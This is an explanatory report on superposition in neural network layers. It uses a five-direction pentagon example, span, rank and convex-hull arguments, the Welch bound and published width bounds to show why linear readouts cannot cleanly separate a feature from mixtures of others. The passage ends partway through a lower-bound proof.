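# Why a linear readout cannot separate a feature from mixtures of other features in superposition

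## Features, directions and readouts

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a succession of lists of numbers, one for each layer. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute, often treat each list as a sum of contributions from separate properties of the input, called features, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than its list has numbers. The contributions then overlap, so a measurement aimed at one feature generally picks up others. The simplest measurement is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, which is also the first thing a typical next layer computes. Geometry determines whether a weighted sum tuned to one feature can distinguish that feature from a combination of others, and five arrows in a plane are enough to show most of what happens.

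### The additive model

A layer with d neurons produces d numbers for each input. These numbers form the *activation vector*, a point in d-dimensional space. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network may represent. Its *feature value* is a number that measures how strongly the property is present in that input, with zero meaning absent.

Most later work starts from a model that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out at the AI company Anthropic. Each feature has a fixed *feature direction*, the vector that one unit of the feature adds to the activation vector. With n features, values z1 to zn and directions a1 to an, the activation vector is

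x = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + … + zn·an

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the French feature has direction (1, 0), and the dog feature has direction (0.6, 0.8). A text in French (value 1) that mentions a dog in passing (value 0.5) then produces the activation vector (1, 0) + (0.3, 0.4) = (1.3, 0.4). The step from feature values to activation vector is a plain sum, although, as Elhage and colleagues point out, working out that a text is in French may take a complicated computation.

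There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards the one that treats features as properties a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They note that cat and car look like features, while cat+car looks like a mixture of features. The argument needs only this distinction between features and mixtures. For a given target feature, a *mixture* is a weighted sum of the directions of other features.

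For a trained network, the equation is a hypothesis, called the *linear representation hypothesis*, and it holds at best approximately. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for a leftover term that the sum misses. It also cites concepts that vary along curves or spread over several dimensions, which a single direction cannot describe. Assuming the equation is exact usually favours the readout, because a leftover term would disturb it further.

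### Readouts and interference

The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For two vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point opposite ways. A *linear readout* is the dot product of the activation vector with a fixed *readout vector*. A *linear probe* is a linear readout whose vector a researcher has fitted to data.

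The obvious readout vector for French is the French direction itself, (1, 0). On the text above it responds with 1.3, although the feature value is 1. The surplus of 0.3 comes from the dog: its value, 0.5, times 0.6, the dot product of the two directions. In general a readout vector b1 aimed at feature 1 responds with

b1·x = z1(b1·a1) + z2(b1·a2) + … + zn(b1·an)

The z1 term is the target's contribution. Every other bracket is an *overlap*, the dot product of the readout vector with the direction of a non-target feature. The terms containing overlaps sum to the *interference*. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call interference positive when another feature's presence raises the measurement and negative when it lowers it. Interference can help the readout, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature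 Geometry*. They trained small networks to compress lists of words from real texts and found that "December" strengthened the readout for "Christmas" in texts containing both.

With only two features in the layer, a better readout vector removes the interference. The vector (1, −0.75) has dot product 1 with the French direction and 0 with the dog direction, so its output is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, the correct value. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair, cat and happy, to show that two feature directions can overlap without interference as long as each readout vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

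This method requires enough dimensions. In a plane, a vector can be perpendicular to two others only if those two lie on the same line. If a third feature is added to the two-neuron layer, the French readout will generally have some interference whichever vector is chosen. In *superposition*, where there are more features than dimensions, at least some feature directions must overlap. A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular directions rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so a suitable readout recovers each value exactly.

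### Five directions in a plane

Five features can share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart, like arrows from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network that learned this layout. In this example, each feature's own direction is also its readout vector. The overlap is 0.309 (the cosine of 72 degrees) between neighbouring directions and −0.809 (the cosine of 144 degrees) between non-neighbours. Each feature has two neighbours and two non-neighbours, so all five have the same set of overlaps.

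| Feature | Angle | Direction | Readout when only feature 1 is active, at value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | a1 = (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | a2 = (0.309, 0.951) | 0.309 |
| 3 | 144° | a3 = (−0.809, 0.588) | −0.809 |
| 4 | 216° | a4 = (−0.809, −0.588) | −0.809 |
| 5 | 288° | a5 = (0.309, −0.951) | 0.309 |

A single active feature changes the readouts of all four other features. When two features are active, they also change each other's readouts. For example, if features 1 and 3 both have value 1, the activation vector is (0.191, 0.588). The readouts for features 1 and 3 are then both 0.191 instead of 1, while the readout for feature 2, which is inactive but whose direction lies between theirs, is 0.618.

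The trouble this causes depends on how many features are active at once. An input is *k-sparse* if at most k features have non-zero values on it. Sparsity is a plausible assumption for language, since any one passage covers only a few of the many possible subjects. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains why sparsity makes superposition possible. Features that combine freely need room for every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. If most combinations rarely or never occur, the network can use that room to represent more features.

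If each of the pentagon's five features is either off (0) or on (1), there are 32 possible patterns. When all five are on, their arrows cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation vector when all five are off. This is a *collision*, in which two different sets of feature values produce the same activation vector, so no decoder can tell them apart. The 16 patterns with two or fewer active features produce 16 different activation vectors.

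### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Elhage and colleagues listed linear access among the advantages of representing features as directions. Features are "linearly accessible" in the sense that a neuron in the next layer can select one and respond to it in a single step. They knew about interference, and the same paper uses a nonlinearity to filter it, so it would be unfair to read the passage as a claim of perfect selection. But the passage does treat access as a consequence of representing features as directions.

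Garg and colleagues distinguish *linear representation*, in which the activation vector is the weighted sum of feature directions, from *linear accessibility*. Linear accessibility requires each feature to have a readout vector whose response stays within a tolerance ε of the feature's value on every input in some stated set, such as all k-sparse inputs with values between −1 and 1. They prove that, as k grows, linear accessibility requires more dimensions than recovering the features with an unrestricted decoder.

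The pentagon has exact linear representation by construction, but its linear accessibility is poor even when at most one feature is active. The vectors a3 and a4 add up to −1.618 times a1, so any readout vector's responses to features 3 and 4 must add up to −1.618 times its response to feature 1. If a readout for feature 1 is to have error at most ε, its responses to features 3 and 4 must stay within ε of zero, which limits its response to feature 1 to at most 2ε/1.618, or 1.236ε. That response must also be at least 1 − ε, so ε must be at least 0.447. The best readout vector, 0.553 times a1, is off by that much on some inputs. A lookup table would identify all 16 of the sparse on/off patterns without error, so the activation vector does contain the information, even though a dot product cannot extract it cleanly.

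The sources use conflicting vocabulary and notation. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni and colleagues, 2024) calls features "linearly represented" when a readout recovers them within ε. Garg and colleagues call this accessibility. In this report, n is the number of features, d the number of dimensions and k the number of active features. Garg and colleagues write m for the number of features, while Shi and colleagues write d for the number of features and m for the number of dimensions.

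### What it means to separate a feature

"A linear readout cannot separate this feature from others" is ambiguous, because it leaves open which inputs the readout has to tell apart.

A readout might only have to distinguish feature 1 alone, at value 1, from mixtures of features 2 to 5. The pentagon readout along a1 can do this if feature values stay between 0 and 1. It gives 1 for feature 1 alone and at most 0.618 for a mixture, so a cut-off at 0.8 separates them. The maximum occurs when features 2 and 5 are at full strength and features 3 and 4 are absent, because features 3 and 4 only lower the readout. The limit on feature values is necessary because larger values of features 2 and 5 could raise a mixture's readout to 1 or more.

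The readout might instead have to tell whether feature 1 is present while other features are also active. This is harder, and the same readout fails at it with only two active features. Features 1 and 3 together give 0.191, while features 2 and 5 together, with feature 1 absent, give 0.618. Any cut-off low enough to detect feature 1 in the first input also falsely detects it in the second. So, over the same range of values, the readout can separate feature 1 alone from mixtures of other features, but it can't reliably tell whether feature 1 is part of a mixture.

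A readout can be used to estimate a feature's value or to detect whether the feature is present. The tolerance ε applies to estimation. Detection only requires a threshold that the response exceeds exactly when the feature is present. Prieto and colleagues make a similar distinction between "presence-coding" features, such as whether a token is the word "cat", and "value-coding" ones, such as a city's map coordinates.

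Garg and colleagues note that if a feature is either off (0) or on (1) and every estimate of it is within less than 1/2 of the truth, a threshold at 1/2 classifies every case correctly. A threshold can also work when the estimates are less accurate than that. For example, when exactly one feature in the pentagon is on, the readout along a1 is 1 if that feature is feature 1, and 0.309 or −0.809 if it is another. A threshold at 0.5 therefore always classifies feature 1 correctly, even though the readout can differ from the feature's true value by as much as 0.809.

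A threshold is harder to choose when active features can take weak values. Vompa (2026) shows in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a threshold can separate active from absent features if the largest error on absent features is smaller than the weakest active value minus the largest error on active features. For example, if no error exceeds 0.2 and active values are at least 0.6, absent features read at most 0.2 and active ones at least 0.4, so a threshold of 0.3 works. With the same errors but active values as low as 0.3, an active feature may read 0.1 while an absent one reads 0.2, so a threshold is no longer guaranteed to work. Vompa also distinguishes two kinds of mistake. Interference from all k active features can cause a false alarm on an absent feature, while interference from the other k − 1 active features can cause a miss on an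 active one.

Whether a readout estimates a feature's value or only detects its presence affects what later layers can compute. Hänni and colleagues consider a network that must combine two features, for example into "both are present" or "at least one is present". If readouts recover each feature within a small tolerance, two neurons can read off the features, and a linear readout of those neurons recovers either combination within a tolerance. If a threshold can only detect whether each feature is present, this method is not guaranteed to recover either combination, even when the two readout vectors are orthogonal.

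## Why a mixture of other features can match a linear readout's target

No readout vector recovers feature 1 of the pentagon with an error below 0.447, because a3 and a4 add up to a multiple of a1. The same problem occurs for any feature whose direction is a weighted sum of the other feature directions. When features outnumber dimensions, there are always at least some features like this.

### When an exact readout exists

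An exact readout for feature 1 is a vector b with b·a1 = 1 and b·aj = 0 for every other feature j. Such a vector exists if and only if a1 lies outside the *span* of the other directions, which is the set of all weighted sums of those directions, with weights of any size and sign.

Suppose first that a1 lies inside the span, so that a1 = c2·a2 + … + cn·an for some weights. Taking the dot product of both sides with b gives

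b·a1 = c2(b·a2) + … + cn(b·an)

If every overlap on the right is zero, then b·a1 is zero too, and the readout does not respond to its own target.

Now suppose a1 lies outside the span. Let p be the point in the span closest to a1, and let r = a1 − p. Then r is nonzero and perpendicular to everything in the span, so r·aj = 0 for every other feature and r·a1 = r·r. Dividing r by r·r gives the exact readout. For the French direction (1, 0) and the dog direction (0.6, 0.8), p is (0.36, 0.48) and r is (0.64, −0.48). Since r·r = 0.64, the readout vector is (1, −0.75), the same one that removed the dog's interference earlier.

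The length of this readout vector is 1 divided by the length of r. When a target is only just outside the span, r is short, so the readout vector must be very long. It then magnifies anything in the activation vector that the additive model leaves out.

In the pentagon, every feature direction lies in the span of any two others, so none of the five features has an exact linear readout. For example, a1 equals both 1.618(a2 + a5) and −0.618(a3 + a4).

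### How many other features move a readout

Feature directions are in *general position* if every choice of d of them is linearly independent, meaning that none of the d is a weighted sum of the rest. In a plane, this requires that no two directions lie on the same line, so the pentagon's directions are in general position. Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon (2011) note in *Full Spark Frames* that a matrix whose entries are independent continuous random variables has this property with probability one. They also prove that checking whether a given matrix has it is computationally hard.

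The vectors perpendicular to a non-zero readout vector form a space of d − 1 dimensions, so at most d − 1 of them can be linearly independent. If the feature directions are in general position, meaning any d of them are linearly independent, the readout can have zero overlap with at most d − 1 features. There are n − 1 features besides the target, so at least n − d of them change the readout's value.

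For the pentagon, n − d is 3, so at least three other features must move any readout of feature 1. All four move the readout along a1. Only three move the readout vector (1, −0.325), which gives 1 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2, and −1, −0.618 and 0.618 for features 3, 4 and 5. Compared with the readout along a1, it removes the interference from feature 2 but doubles the interference from feature 5, the other neighbour of feature 1.

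Any single feature that moves a readout b can match the target's response on it. One unit of feature j produces the response b·aj, so (b·a1)/(b·aj) units produce b·a1, the same response as one unit of feature 1. On the readout along a1, feature 2 has overlap 0.309, so 3.236a2 (1/0.309 = 3.236) gives the response 1. On the readout (1, −0.325), feature 2 has zero overlap and cannot match the target at any value, but 1.618a5 can.

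When features greatly outnumber dimensions, nearly all of them affect every readout. With a million features in general position in a 4,096-dimensional layer, at least 995,904 non-target features overlap with any given readout vector. But this count doesn't limit how small each overlap can be. A feature with an overlap of 0.01 needs a value of 100 to match a target at value 1, which may never occur.

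### Features that keep a dimension to themselves

Feature directions in trained networks need not be in general position. Shi and colleagues report that several arrangements in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks sit in mutually perpendicular blocks. For example, ten features in four dimensions could form two pentagons in perpendicular planes. A readout vector in one plane then has zero overlap with all five features in the other, while general position would permit at most d − 1 = 3. Each feature is still in the span of the others in its own plane, so it has no exact readout.

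A linear readout can separate a feature from every mixture of the others if the feature's direction lies outside their span. For example, if we add a third dimension to the pentagon and give a sixth feature the direction (0, 0, 1), the readout vector (0, 0, 1) recovers that feature's value exactly, whatever the values of the other five.

At most d − 1 features can be exempt when n exceeds d. In any weighted sum of feature directions that equals zero, every exempt feature has weight zero, because otherwise its direction would be a combination of the others. The exempt directions are therefore independent of each other and of the span of the remaining directions. If s features are exempt, their directions span s dimensions, and the remaining directions, as long as they are not zero, add at least one more, so s + 1 is at most d.

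Reaching that maximum of d − 1 exempt features requires all the remaining directions to lie on a single line. In three dimensions, for example, two of six features can be exempt only if the other four point along the same line, in one direction or its opposite. If the features are in general position, none is exempt, because any d of the others span the whole space.

Shi and colleagues describe a related quantity called *feature capacity*, which measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. For directions of length 1, it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared dot products of the feature's direction with all n directions, including itself. It equals 1 only for a feature perpendicular to every other, and the capacities of all features add up to at most d. Each pentagon feature has capacity 1/2.5 = 0.4, so the five capacities add up to 2, the maximum in two dimensions. A feature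 with capacity below 1 can still have an exact readout. When only French and dog share the layer, the French direction has capacity 1/1.36, or about 0.74, and (1, −0.75) still reads it exactly.

### The rank argument

The same limit follows from looking at all n readouts together. Put their responses in a table with one row for each readout and one column for each feature, so that row i and column j hold bi·aj. Perfect readouts for all features would produce the identity table, with 1 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. For the pentagon, with each feature's own direction as its readout vector, the table is:

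| Readout along | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| a2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| a3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| a4 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
| a5 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

The *rank* of a table is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent. Every row here is a weighted sum of the same two lists, the first coordinates of the five feature directions and their second coordinates, with the two entries of the readout vector as weights. The rank is therefore at most 2. For example, the first row is 1.618 times the sum of the second and fifth rows. In general, each row is a weighted sum of d lists, so the rank is at most d. The identity table has rank n, so no choice of readout vectors can produce it when n exceeds d.

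The rank argument shows that at least one readout must fail, while the span argument identifies which ones. Rank also gives a lower bound on the total failure. The squared differences between the table and the identity add up to at least n − d, as Shi and colleagues note.

Adding a constant to each readout hardly changes the limit, because it raises the rank by at most one, but it can help in special cases. For example, if three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and exactly one feature is on, at value 1, then (2/3)(a1·x) + 1/3 equals 1 when that feature is feature 1 and 0 otherwise. If no feature is on, it equals 1/3 instead of 0.

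The rank argument does not depend on the angles between the feature directions. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which all the feature directions point almost the same way, yet linear readouts recover every feature within ε on k-sparse inputs. They start from nearly perpendicular vectors, add one long shared vector to all the feature directions, and add a different long shared vector, nearly perpendicular to the rest, to all the readout vectors. Each readout vector is then almost perpendicular to its own feature's direction, but their dot product stays close to 1 because both vectors are long.

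### Equal responses and equal activation vectors

A mixture can match the target's response while producing a different activation vector, or it can produce the target's activation vector itself. Both happen in the pentagon when feature 1 has value 1:

| Mixture | Activation vector | Response of readout a1 | Same vector as a1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.236a2 | (1, 3.078) | 1 | No |
| −1.236a3 | (1, −0.727) | 1 | No |
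| 1.618(a2 + a5) | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| −0.618(a3 + a4) | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes |

The readout along a1 returns the first coordinate and discards the second, so it gives 1 for every point on the vertical line through (1, 0), including 3.236a2. A decoder that also used the second coordinate could tell 3.236a2 from a1. But the mixture 1.618(a2 + a5) is a collision because it equals a1, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart from the activation vector alone.

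Collisions arise because some non-zero sets of feature values cancel out and produce a zero activation vector. Adding such a set to an input's feature values leaves the activation vector unchanged. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compare the layer to the flat shadow of a solid object. The sets that cancel form a space of at least n − d dimensions. In the pentagon, this space has three dimensions and includes, for example, the values 1 for feature 1, −1.618 for features 2 and 5, and 0 for features 3 and 4.

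One other feature can match a readout's response, but a collision, in which other features reproduce a1 exactly, takes many more in a large layer. If the feature directions are in general position, any d of them are linearly independent, so no combination of fewer than d other features can equal a1. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, at least 4,096 other features would have to be active at once to reproduce a single feature exactly.

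The *spark* of a set of directions is the size of its smallest linearly dependent subset. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, showed that if an input has fewer active features than half the spark, no other set of feature values with as few active features produces the same activation vector. If one did, subtracting one set of values from the other would give a dependent set smaller than the spark. In general position the spark is d + 1, the largest value possible when n exceeds d. For the pentagon it is 3, so two different inputs with one active feature each never produce the same vector. An input with two active features can produce the same vector as another input. For example, 1.618(a2 + a5) equals a1. The 16 sparse on/off patterns produce distinct vectors only because their values are restricted to 0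 and 1.

A large spark only rules out different sparse inputs producing exactly the same activation vector, so a small error can still make them indistinguishable. Alexeev and colleagues point out that a set of directions can be independent but close to dependent, so that different sparse inputs produce nearly the same activation vector. They also mention that Steiner equiangular tight frames, a family of evenly spread directions, have a particularly small spark, so keeping directions well apart does not guarantee a large one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use a stronger condition, the *restricted isometry property*. For sets of feature values with at most 2k non-zero entries, it requires the squared length of the activation vector to stay within a fixed fraction of the summed squares of the feature values. Two k-sparse inputs with clearly different feature values then have clearly different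 activation vectors.

### The values a matching mixture needs

This algebra allows feature values of any size and sign. If they are never negative and have a maximum, a matching mixture may not exist.

When feature values are 0 or 1, as before, features 2 to 5 can raise the readout along a1 to at most 0.618, so the readout can still separate them from feature 1 active alone. If their values can go up to c instead, their strongest response is 0.618c. This reaches 1 when c is 1.618, and a2 and a5 can then reproduce a1 exactly. In a layer with many more features, small positive overlaps can add up to 1 without any value exceeding 1, if enough of those features are active together.

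Other features need smaller values to match a weaker target. If feature 1 has value 0.3, feature 2 can match its readout with a value of 0.971. If feature 1 has value 0.5, features 2 and 5 at 0.809 each produce the same activation vector. So in a layer where every value lies between 0 and 1, mixtures can match a weak target but not one at full strength.

Negative values make matching easier. If values can range from −1 to 1, setting features 3 and 4 both to −0.618 matches feature 1 at full strength.

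If feature values cannot be negative, one extra dimension can prevent the other features from matching the readout's target. Suppose each pentagon feature also adds 1 to a third coordinate, so that feature 1 has direction (1, 0, 1), feature 2 has (0.309, 0.951, 1), and so on. The readout vector (1.447, 0, −0.447) gives 1 for feature 1, 0 for features 2 and 5, and −1.618 for features 3 and 4. Features 2 to 5 therefore cannot raise this readout above 0, however large their values. Consistent with the general-position count, n − d = 2 of these features still move the readout, but both lower it. By symmetry, every feature has such a readout. The same construction works for any number of directions spaced evenly around the circle, although the readout vectors get longer as the directions get closer together.

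The central claim is therefore weaker when features cannot be negative. A matching mixture always exists for a target inside the span of the other features, but for some arrangements every matching mixture contains a negative value. Even then, the readout is unreliable when other features are active alongside its target. In the three-dimensional example, features 1 and 3 together, which include the target, give −0.618, less than the 0 that feature 2 gives alone.

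The feature values that occur may be restricted in other ways. Shi and colleagues observe that strong correlations can confine the values to a subspace that a linear readout recovers. If only features 1 and 2 of the pentagon were active, the readout (1, −0.325) would recover feature 1 exactly on every input, because the mixtures that cause its errors would never occur.

### The convex-hull condition

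A readout with a cut-off divides the space of activation vectors into two *half-spaces*, one on each side of a flat boundary. Whether any readout can put a target on one side and every mixture in a set on the other depends on the set's *convex hull*. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the mixtures, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For a finite set of points in a plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

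If the target's activation vector lies in the convex hull of the mixtures' vectors, no linear readout can separate it from the mixtures. The target's vector is then a weighted average of some of the mixtures' vectors, so its response on any linear readout is the same weighted average of their responses. An average cannot exceed every number that goes into it, so at least one mixture gives a response at least as high as the target's.

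If the target lies outside the hull of a finite set, some readout vector gives a higher response for the target than for anything in the hull. One such vector runs to the target from the closest point in the hull. For on/off mixtures of features 2 to 5, the closest point to a1 = (1, 0) is a2 + a5 = (0.618, 0). The vector from that point to a1 has the same direction as a1, so a1 is the best direction for this task.

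If each of the other features can take any value in an interval, independently of the rest, the set of mixtures equals its convex hull. If no linear readout can separate a target at a given value from these mixtures, then some mixture must equal the target exactly, which is a collision. When the set has gaps, for example because only a few features can be active at once, a linear readout can fail to separate the target even without a collision.

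Suppose that at most one pentagon feature is active at a time but its value can vary. No two inputs then have the same representation, since no two feature directions lie on the same line. But a1 is exactly halfway between 3.236a2 and 3.236a5, so any linear readout's response to a1 is the average of its responses to those two, and at least one of those responses is as high as the response to a1. The readout along a1 gives 1 for all three. With the response to a1 held at 1, changing the readout vector to lower the response to one neighbour raises the response to the other. For example, the readout (1, −0.325) gives 0 for 3.236a2 but 2 for 3.236a5. The same problem occurs when all three inputs shrink in proportion. Feature 1 at 0.3, for instance, is halfway between feature 2 alone at 0.971 and feature 5 alone at 0.971.

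Detecting the target among other active features means separating the activation vectors of inputs that contain it from those of inputs that don't. A linear readout with a cut-off can separate two finite sets only if their convex hulls do not meet. In the pentagon with on/off values and at most two active features, the hulls for feature 1 meet. The point halfway between a1 + a3 and a1 + a4, both of which contain feature 1, is (0.191, 0). That point is also 0.309 times a2 + a5, so it lies on the line segment between the activation vectors for the empty input and the input with features 2 and 5, neither of which contains feature 1. The readout along a1 was already known to fail here, and this shows that every other linear readout fails too, even though all 16 activation vectors are different.

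Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the same effect by counting feature 1 as present when its value exceeds 0.5. The boundary between present and absent is flat in the space of feature values, and it stays flat in a layer with as many dimensions as features. When sparse inputs are compressed into fewer dimensions, the inputs with and without feature 1 can still occupy separate regions, but the boundary between them has to bend.

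## How many active features a linear readout can withstand in the worst case

In the pentagon, every linear readout fails when two features can be active at once. A wider layer can keep its feature directions farther apart, so its readouts still work with more active features. The strictest requirement is linear accessibility on all k-sparse inputs with feature values between −1 and 1, which means that every readout stays within the error tolerance ε no matter which features are active. To meet this requirement, the width d must grow almost as fast as the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the number of features n.

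### Overlaps and the Welch bound

Suppose first that each feature's direction has length 1 and is also its readout vector. Let μ be the largest absolute overlap between any two of the n directions. An active feature then adds at most μ to the interference in any other feature's readout. Up to k other features can be active, or k − 1 if the target is active too. The error is therefore at most kμ, and all the readouts work if μ is at most ε/k.

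A limit on how small μ can be comes from an inequality about square tables of numbers. For any such table of rank r,

(sum of the diagonal entries)² ≤ r × (sum of the squares of all entries)

For a symmetric table, the diagonal entries add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, and the squares of all entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. At most r eigenvalues are non-zero, so the inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. A similar argument with singular values covers non-symmetric tables.

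The dot products of the n feature directions with each other form a table of rank at most d. Its diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to n, while the squares of all its entries add up to at most n + n(n − 1)μ². So n² is at most d times that sum, which rearranges to

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

This is the *Welch bound*, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. Shi and colleagues derive it this way, and Alon's *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* proves the same inequality as a lower bound on rank.

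For three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, the Welch bound is 0.5, which equals the size of their overlaps. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 0.612, but the pentagon's largest overlap is 0.809. No other layout of five directions in a plane has a smaller largest overlap, because at least two of any five lines through a point in a plane are within 36 degrees of each other, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.809. When n is much larger than d, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.0156.

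Keeping every overlap at or below ε/k requires a width d of at least about k²/ε², because the largest overlap μ cannot be much below 1/√d. Shi and colleagues point out that this limits one way of guaranteeing accurate readouts. Accurate readouts may still be possible in narrower layers, where some overlaps exceed ε/k.

### Random directions and a sufficient width

Garg and colleagues show that random directions achieve small enough overlaps at a width of order k² log n. Each direction gets d entries, and a coin toss decides whether each entry is 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two such directions is the average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random numbers, the overlap exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most n²e^(−dμ²/2). Setting this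 equal to a small failure probability δ, and μ equal to ε/k, gives

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ))

With a million features, 20 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% failure probability, the overlaps may be as large as 0.5/20 = 0.025, so the first factor is 3,200. The second is 27.631 + 4.605 = 32.236. Their product is 103,156 dimensions, about a tenth of the number of features. The 1% is the chance of drawing an unsuitable set of directions. If the draw succeeds, the readouts are accurate on every 20-sparse input. If we only need a suitable set of directions to exist, 88,420 dimensions are enough, because the ln(1/δ) term drops out.

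This width grows slowly with the number of features. Going from a million features to a trillion raises it from 103,156 to about 192,000. It grows much faster with the number of active features, since doubling k quadruples it. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, with the same tolerance and failure probability, the formula allows about 226 billion features if at most three are active at once. It allows about 889,000 for four active features and only about 2,800 for five, which is fewer than the number of dimensions, so giving each feature its own dimension would work better.

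These widths are sufficient but probably larger than necessary, because the argument assumes that every active feature's overlap with the target is the largest in the layer and that all the overlaps push the readout in the same direction.

### Readout vectors that differ from feature directions

Feature directions can overlap heavily without disturbing any readout, as in the layers that Garg and colleagues built by adding long shared vectors. So showing that too many directions in too few dimensions must overlap, as the Welch bound does, is not enough to prove that a width near k² is also necessary.

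A slightly simpler version of their construction makes the arithmetic exact. It starts with any unit vectors c1 to cn that serve as their own readout vectors, and adds two dimensions to the layer. Feature i gets the direction ai = (ci, 3, 0) and the readout vector bi = (ci, 0, 3). The added entries contribute zero to bi·aj, so bi·aj = ci·cj for every pair, and every readout responds exactly as before.

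The angles have changed, though. Each vector now has length √10, and the cosine between a feature's direction and its own readout vector is 1/10, an angle of 84 degrees. If the original directions were nearly perpendicular, any two feature directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, an angle of 26 degrees. In the pentagon, the cosine between neighbouring directions rises from 0.309 to 0.931, and between non-neighbours from −0.809 to 0.819, while the table of responses stays the same. Replacing 3 with a large enough number brings the feature directions arbitrarily close together. Garg and colleagues take the shared vectors from the same nearly perpendicular set as the other directions instead of giving them separate dimensions. This adds some interference, but the width they need is still of order k² log n.

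So a proof that feature directions must overlap does not establish whether readouts must fail. Proving that they must fail would require ruling out every choice of readout vectors, including those nearly perpendicular to the features they read.

A tight limit on the lengths of the vectors would restore the usual picture, in which each readout vector lies close to its feature's direction and the feature directions are nearly orthogonal. When a feature has value 1, its readout must return at least 1 − ε, so if no feature direction or readout vector is longer than γ, the cosine of the angle between a feature's direction and its readout vector is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With all vectors of length 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, each readout vector must lie within 8.2 degrees of its feature's direction, and any two feature directions must be at least 81 degrees apart. The construction with the two extra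 dimensions avoids this only because its vectors are longer.

The distinction also applies to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express activation vectors as sparse sums of learned directions. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector for reading each feature and a decoder vector for writing it, and in practice the two differ. Garg and colleagues note that this has led to confusion about which is the feature's true direction. In their framework, a feature has both a direction and a readout vector, and the two don't need to be aligned for the readout to be accurate.

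### The lower bound for every choice of readouts

Garg and colleagues prove that, whatever the feature directions and readout vectors, linear accessibility on k-sparse inputs requires a width of at least

constant × (k²/log k) × log(n/k)

where the constant depends only on ε. Their proof returns to the table of responses bi·aj, whose rank is at most d. Its diagonal entries are at least 1 − ε, because each readout must respond correctly when its own feature is active alone.

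An off-diagonal entry is *large* if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. If a row contains 2k large entries, then by the pigeonhole principle at least k of them have the same sign. When k features with same-sign entries are set to 1 and all others, including the row's target, are set to 0, the readout should be 0, but the k contributions add up to more than ε in absolute value. So if every readout is accurate to within ε, no row can contain 2k large entries. The rest of the proof shows that a layer that is too narrow always has such a row.

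This failure uses only feature values of 0 and 1. If features can also take negative values, k large entries are enough to cause it, whatever the signs of the entries, because each feature's value can take the sign that makes the contributions add up.

The argument first uses Alon's lower bound on the rank of a matrix close to the identity. If an n × n matrix has ones on the diagonal and every other entry is at most μ in absolute value, with μ between 1/√n and 1/2, then its rank is at least a constant times log n / (μ² log(1/μ)). The inequality behind the Welch bound gives a lower bound of only n/(1 + (n − 1)μ²), which never exceeds 1/μ², however many features there are.

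Alon gets the factor that grows with n by raising every entry of the table to a power p. The 1s on the diagonal stay the same and the small entries shrink, so the new table is closer to the identity and must have a high rank. But the original table also limits that rank. Every row of the original is a weighted sum of the same d lists, so every row of the new table is a weighted sum of entry-by-entry products of p of those lists, with repeats allowed. For p = 3 there are d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 such products, so the new table's rank is at most that number.

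For example, with a million features and μ = 0.1, the simpler inequality requires at least 100 dimensions. Cubing the entries reduces the largest off-diagonal entry to 0.001, so by the same inequality the cubed table has rank at least 500,000. Since d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 first reaches that number at d = 144, the layer needs at least 144 dimensions.

Applied to the whole table, Alon's bound shows only that a narrow layer has at least one large entry, and a single overlap slightly above ε/k does no harm. Garg and colleagues therefore apply the bound to every smaller table that keeps the rows and columns of only r = n/(4k + 1) features. Removing rows and columns cannot raise the rank, so each smaller table also has rank at most d. If d is too small for a table of r features without large entries, every group of r features must contain an *interfering pair*, meaning two features where at least one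 disturbs the other's readout by more than ε/k.

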